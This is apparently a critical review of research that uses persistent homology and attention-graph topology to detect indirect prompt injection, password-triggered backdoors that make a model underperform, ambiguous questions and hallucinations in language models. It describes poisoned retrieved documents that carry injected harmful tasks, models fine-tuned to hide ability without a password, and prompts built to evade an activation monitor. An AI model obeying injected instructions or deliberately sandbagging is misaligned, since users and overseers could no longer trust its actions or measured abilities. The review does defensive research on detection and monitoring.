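*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) applies persistent homology to six open language models with 3.8 to 70 billion weights. Its main subject is indirect prompt injection, in which a model reads a document for a user and may follow instructions that someone else put there. The dataset has more than 62,000 examples, each combining a user's request with a retrieved text. In the poisoned examples, the text also contains an injected task, taken from benchmarks of harmful requests.

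They recorded the last-token activation at five layers of each model. At each layer they drew 64 subsamples of 4,096 clean activations and 64 of 4,096 poisoned ones, computed a barcode for each subsample in dimensions 0 and 1, and summarised it with 41 statistics. They dropped statistics that correlated strongly with one already kept, which left between four and nine for Mistral 7B. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 70% of the summaries to tell clean from poisoned. It labelled every remaining summary correctly at all five layers of all six models.

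Fay and colleagues call the difference "topological compression" because the poisoned clouds typically have fewer loops than the clean ones. These loops also form later and last longer. The term does not refer to the size of the cloud, since the poisoned activations are further apart than the clean ones and typically have a higher mean death in dimension 0.

Enlarging a cloud raises the mean death and lengthens the loops' bars without changing the number of loops, so those two parts of the signature could result from a change in size alone. The number of loops is therefore the best evidence that the shape has changed, but it is also the least consistent part of the signature. In Mistral, the clean clouds had 119 to 166 more loops than the poisoned ones from layer 8 onwards, but only about four more at layer 1. In Phi-3-mini, the smallest model, the poisoned clouds had 136 more loops than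 the clean ones at the last layer. In the 70-billion-weight Llama 3, the difference had no consistent direction.

The poisoned prompts also differ from the clean ones in ways unrelated to an attack. They contain a second task, often on a harmful subject, and this variety could spread the activations out by itself. A useful control would be prompts in which the user openly asks for two things, including things the model should refuse.

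### Labelling sets and labelling single prompts

Fay and colleagues compared their classifier with three standard methods that fit a flat boundary between two classes. They trained these on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned activations from Mistral, either unchanged or after a sparse autoencoder had reduced each one to 128 numbers. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes the reduced version only for logistic regression, where that version did worst.

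| Layer | Linear discriminant analysis | Support vector machine | Logistic regression | Logistic regression, reduced | Barcodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5 | 88.75 | 87.0 | 74.25 | 100 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 99.5 | 62.25 | 100 |
| 16 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 67.25 | 100 |
| 24 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96.0 | 100 |
| 32 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

They conclude that the barcode summaries generally outperform the linear methods, particularly in early layers. But the barcode classifier has a much easier task, because it labels a set of 4,096 activations that all belong to the same class, while the linear methods label one activation at a time. Suppose some measurement differs between the classes by a tenth of its standard deviation. A classifier using that measurement would label a single activation correctly 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. The average over 4,096 activations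 fluctuates 64 times less, so a classifier using the average would label a whole set correctly 99.9% of the time.

A fair comparison would take a majority vote of each linear method's predictions over many activations. Logistic regression classifies about 87% of single activations correctly at layer 1. If it is equally accurate on both classes and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 activations would be wrong less than once in 100,000. Under the same assumptions, even the lowest accuracy in the table, 62.25%, would give practically no errors in a vote over 4,096 activations. The perfect scores in the last column therefore do not show that barcodes contain more information about attacks than a linear probe uses.

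### Do the training and test sets overlap?

The 64 subsamples for each class contain 262,144 activations in total, about four times the number of examples in the whole collection, so the same activations must appear in many subsamples. Fay and colleagues split the data into training and test sets only after computing the summaries, which leaves about 45 training subsamples per class. If half of the 62,000 examples are clean, an activation in a clean test subsample has a 99.8% chance of also being in at least one training subsample.

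The classifier cannot memorise individual activations, because its input is only a few statistics of each set. But any two finite collections of prompts differ slightly, and with this much overlap, the test shows only that the classifier can tell these two collections apart, not that the difference would reappear in new prompts. A direct check would be to split the clean activations at random into two groups and run the same procedure on them. Fay and colleagues ran such a check for two simpler measures of spread, but report none for the barcode classifier.

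Another of their experiments partly answers the objection. At layers 16 and 32 of Mistral, 30 subsamples of only 100 activations per class were enough for perfect cross-validation accuracy. If the classes are equal in size, only about 7% of the activations in a test subsample would also be in the training data, so the overlap is unlikely to explain the result at those layers. Layer 1 needed more data. All the prompts come from the same collection, so the experiment does not test other kinds of injection.

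### Spacing or loops?

Fay and colleagues regard the classifier mainly as a descriptive tool. They acknowledge that linear probes can separate clean from poisoned activations very accurately, but point out that probes do not explain how the two sets differ geometrically. They are interested in which statistics the classifier relies on.

The mean death in dimension 0 ranked first at every layer of Mistral. These deaths are the edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree, so their mean is the tree's average edge length. The main difference is therefore that poisoned activations are further apart, which an analyst could also learn from the average distance to the nearest neighbour.

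Fay and colleagues argue that this does not make loops unimportant. The mean death represents a large block of correlated statistics, many of which describe loops, and theory also links the deaths of connected pieces to the births of loops. This is a fair warning against reading too much into the ranking. But if the loop statistics mostly rise and fall with the spacing, the spacing alone can replace them. The better evidence for loops is that their number correlated only weakly with the other statistics that Fay and colleagues kept at layers 8, 16 and 24 of Mistral, so it may carry separate information there.

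A simpler statistic may still capture that information. Points along a straight line form no loops, and random clouds generally form more loops as they vary in more directions. The participation ratio measures how evenly the variance is spread over directions, so it is a natural baseline for the number of loops. One could train a classifier on nearest-neighbour spacing and the participation ratio, then add the loop statistics to see whether accuracy improves on small subsamples, where it is not already perfect.

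In a second analysis, Fay and colleagues computed a separate barcode for each prompt. They plotted each neuron as a point, with its activation in one layer on the horizontal axis and its activation in the next layer on the vertical axis. Most points lie near the diagonal because consecutive layers have similar activations. In Mistral, clean prompts had greater total loop persistence in early layers, while poisoned prompts had more after about layer 12. Phi-3-mini showed no such crossover in the original activations. The difference between clean and poisoned prompts vanished when the researchers shuffled the neurons, so it depends on how each neuron's activation changes between layers.

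When both coordinates have mean 0 and variance 1, the variance of the points perpendicular to the diagonal is 1 − r, where r is the correlation between the two layers. Shuffling the neurons also destroys this correlation, so the shuffled control does not rule out correlation as the explanation. The obvious baseline is r. Fay and colleagues report averages over 1,000 prompts of each class, but not how accurately a single barcode identifies a poisoned prompt.

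### Backdoors and withheld abilities

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trains into a model so that it appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In 2021, Songzhu Zheng and colleagues used persistent homology to look for backdoored image classifiers. They treated neurons as points, with strongly correlated neurons close together, and found that backdoored networks had shortcuts linking early layers to late ones. One could also look for such links by searching the table of correlations directly, so that search is a sensible baseline for the topological method.

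To study a backdoor that hides a language model's ability, Fay and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to answer test questions correctly when the prompt contained a password and incorrectly otherwise. The barcode classifier again distinguished the activations in the two conditions without error.

The direction of the difference was less consistent than for prompt injection. If underperforming produced topological compression, loops should form later when the password is missing. In Mistral, they formed later at the first two layers studied but earlier at the other three, by about 15 units of distance at the last layer. The difference in mean death in dimension 0 also changed direction between layers. This contradicts the paper's claim that a consistent signature appears across both kinds of attack.

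The two sets of prompts could also be easy to separate because only one contains the password. Giving both sets to the original model, before fine-tuning, would show how much of the difference comes from the extra text. The experiment also depends on knowing the password. Someone checking an unfamiliar model normally wouldn't know it and could record activations only from prompts without it, so a useful detector would have to distinguish a model with a backdoor from one that has none.

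### One barcode per question

A language model can also give a poor answer because the question is unclear. "When did the film come out?" may have different answers in different countries, and a good response would point this out. In *TIPS*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to detect such questions before the model answers. They treated the activations of the question's tokens at one layer as a point cloud. This gives every question its own barcode, so the method can score one input at a time.

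They reduced each barcode to seven numbers. Three describe connected pieces: the mean length of the bars, how evenly the total length is spread across them, and the share of it in the five longest. The other four describe loops, including whether there are any. They then trained a logistic regression on these numbers.

The first dataset, AmbigQA, contains pairs of ambiguous and clarified questions, with 8,288 for training and 2,370 for testing. The second, CLAMBER, has one category for clear questions and eight for different kinds of problem, such as a missing time or place. The baselines were several ways of asking the model itself and a linear probe on seven selected neurons. The table shows the average macro-F1 score over eight open models. Macro-F1 combines the share of cases a method finds with the share of its alarms that are correct, and averages the result over the categories.

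| Dataset | Seven barcode statistics | Seven neurons | Best prompting method on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, two categories | 78.6 | 75.5 | 54.1 |
| CLAMBER, nine categories | 39.4 | 36.6 | 35.8 |

The barcode statistics beat the neurons in five of the eight models on AmbigQA and in seven on CLAMBER. For both Gemma models, asking the model directly worked better on CLAMBER. Limiting the probe to seven neurons makes the two methods equally compact, but a detector needs to beat a probe trained on the whole activation, which a practitioner could use instead.

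Question length is another possible explanation. A clarified question usually has more tokens because it contains extra details, and the share of the five longest bars depends strongly on the number of tokens. If all bars were equally long, the share would be 5/7, or 71%, for a question of eight tokens and 5/13, or 38%, for one of 14. The AmbigQA scores for the barcode statistics also vary little between models, from 78.0 to 79.3, compared with 66.5 to 83.6 for the neurons. This would be expected if the statistics mostly reflect the text and not how a particular model processes it. None of the baselines uses the number of tokens, although this would be easy to test.

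Jiang and colleagues also prove that two of the seven numbers can separate clear from ambiguous questions if the ambiguous ones form widely separated groups or rings, the clear ones do not, and the model distorts these arrangements only slightly. The theorem does not show that real questions meet these conditions. The classifiers were trained and tested on the same dataset, so the results do not show whether a detector trained on AmbigQA would work on questions from another source.

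The last experiment used the barcodes to change the model's behaviour. For each ambiguous question, the method found training questions with similar barcode statistics, some that the model had handled well and some that it had answered directly despite the ambiguity. It then added the average difference between the two groups' activations to the model's own. Averaged over two models and two datasets, the model gave an acceptable response, such as a request for clarification, in 51% of cases, compared with 27% for steering based on seven neurons. But the neuron method used one direction for all questions and changed only seven coordinates. Choosing the training questions by ordinary similarity between activations, or at random, would show whether the barcodes contribute anything.

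### Graphs of attention

Attention heads offer another way to get a topological summary of a single text. For every pair of tokens, a head computes a weight that measures how much one token contributes to the other's next activation. The tokens form a graph whose edges have these weights.

In *Betti numbers of attention graphs is all you really need*, Kushnareva, Piontkovski and Piontkovskaya (2022) used such graphs from BERT, an early language model, to classify texts. They kept the edges above each of six weight thresholds and counted the pieces and loops. Across 144 heads, this gave 1,728 numbers per text, which they used in a logistic regression. The regression was 90.6% accurate on film reviews, compared with 91.7% for BERT's usual classifier. On spam messages it was 98.9% accurate, compared with 98.7%, but the test had only 556 messages, so the lead was about one message. They had fine-tuned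 BERT for each task before extracting the graphs, so the attention weights already reflected the labels.

These loops are simpler than those in a Rips complex because nobody fills in the triangles. As Kushnareva and colleagues note, the number of loops in a graph is then

β₁ = edges − vertices + β₀.

The number of loops can be calculated from the numbers of tokens, strong links and connected pieces, so it adds no further information. The simplest baseline for this method is therefore the number of links above each threshold.

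More recent work applies attention graphs to hallucinations, fluent answers that are false or unsupported by the source text. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) describes two topological methods. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* (2025) measures how far the response's tokens diverge from the prompt's tokens in a few selected heads and averages the results. *HalluZig* (2026) uses zigzag persistence to follow the graphs through the layers and trains a classifier on the resulting barcodes. It reports that this method outperforms strong baselines, transfers between models and allows reliable early detection, but requires a lot of computation for long texts.

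Graphs can help detect hallucinations without homology. In *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025) trained a graph neural network on both attention weights and activations. This kind of network learns directly from a graph's nodes and edges. They report that it consistently outperformed other leading methods and showed promising results on datasets it had not been trained on. To show that barcodes add something, researchers would need to compare them with such a network on the same answers, including answers from new datasets.

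The choice of baseline also limits what *Structural Graph Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2026) can show. It uses graphs of correlated neurons, without persistent homology, to detect hallucinations in three models that process images and text. The graphs outperformed a baseline that used only average word vectors from the question and answer. The paper presents this result as evidence that the graphs are informative and does not present the method as a competitive detector.

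An even simpler signal is a model's uncertainty about each next token, which can be calculated from its output probabilities. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, measured this uncertainty as the entropy of those probabilities in four families of models. Entropy ranked a fabricated answer and a correct one in the right order 75.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 63% for response length alone. Entropy is not always reliable, because the models were more confident about invented citations than about real ones. Attention graphs could be valuable if they catch such cases, so researchers should compare them with entropy there.

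### Reliability of a model for tables

TabPFN is a transformer that makes predictions from tables. It receives rows with known answers together with the rows to predict, and needs no further training. Hu and Ghelichi (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Context-Level Reliability in TabPFN*, tested whether the shape of its activations shows when its predictions are unreliable. They created 180 artificial tables from six shapes, including a distorted circle, two linked rings and a trefoil knot. They made each shape progressively harder, for example by adding noise or irrelevant columns.

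They linked the activations of each row that TabPFN had to predict to their four nearest neighbours, then used zigzag persistence to follow the connected pieces and loops through the model's 12 layers. They measured reliability by the average gap between TabPFN's confidence in its prediction and the true probability that it was right, which they could calculate because they had generated the data. Across all 180 tables, the number of bars for connected pieces had a rank correlation of 0.51 with this gap, but only 0.25 with the actual error rate. For larger tables made from the distorted circle alone, the correlation with the gap was 0.92.

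The last figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the number of bars in these 45 tables also had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the difficulty level the researchers set. Anything that grows with difficulty, such as the noise in the input, would also correlate with the gap. A stricter test would check whether, among tables of equal difficulty, those with more bars have less reliable predictions. The paper also doesn't compare the number of bars with a simpler baseline, such as the average distance between activations or TabPFN's average confidence.

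The relationship also changes with the data. More loop persistence was associated with more errors for the linked rings (correlation 0.83) but with fewer errors for the trefoil knot (−0.47). For the circle, the total length of long-lasting loops rose with difficulty when there were 300 rows to predict and fell when there were 2,500 or 5,000. A threshold that flags unreliable answers for one table could therefore flag reliable ones for another.

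Hu and Ghelichi suggest using these measures to flag risky datasets before anyone trusts TabPFN's predictions. But TabPFN users already have rows with known answers, so they can hide some of those answers, let the model predict them and count the errors. The barcodes could still be useful when new data drift away from the labelled rows, but the experiments did not test this and used only artificial data.

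### What a deployed monitor would need

A monitor for prompt injection has to judge each request before the model acts on it. Fay and colleagues' method can't do this because each cloud combines activations from 4,096 requests. Waiting for a full batch wouldn't solve the problem, because they trained their classifier on sets that were entirely clean or entirely poisoned, while a real stream might contain one attack in thousands of requests. If poisoned activations are 10% further apart and make up 1% of a batch, the average spacing changes by only about 0.1%. Each barcode also took about 37 seconds to compute on a data-centre graphics processor. Clouds made from one prompt's tokens or neurons don't need a batch, and a short prompt gives a small cloud that is quick to analyse.

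False alarms are also a serious problem when attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of a million requests contain an injection. A monitor that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of normal requests would raise about 10,100 alarms, of which only 95 would be real. Accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of clean and poisoned prompts is a poor guide to this problem. A more useful measure is how many attacks a monitor finds when people can check only a fixed share of requests. Mason and Anand report this kind of measure for fabricated answers, with 10%, 20% and 30% of answers checked. Entropy beat the signals available from the text alone by 2.5 to 3.9 percentage points at these levels.

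A linear probe and the topological method would need to run on the same individual inputs, at the same false-alarm rate. The test should include applications, languages and attacks absent from training, and harmless prompts that resemble attacks in length and subject. If the barcode statistics detect attacks that the probe misses, combining the two would be worthwhile even if the probe is better on its own.

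Attackers also change their methods once they know how a monitor works. Fay and colleagues took a first step toward testing this with prompts from a public competition, some of which contestants had designed to evade a different activation-based detector. At layer 16 of Mistral, the clean cloud had 12 loops and the attack cloud had four. But the clean barcode had 64 bars in dimension 0 and the attack barcode had 50, so the attack cloud had fewer distinct points, which alone tends to reduce the number of loops. The mean death in dimension 0, the most informative statistic in the main experiment, was lower for the attacks, although it should have been higher. Fay and colleagues attribute this to a few attack prompts with very similar activations, and rely on the median, which was higher. The contestants had no reason to evade a topological monitor, so the experiment does not show how well one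 would detect attacks designed to evade it.
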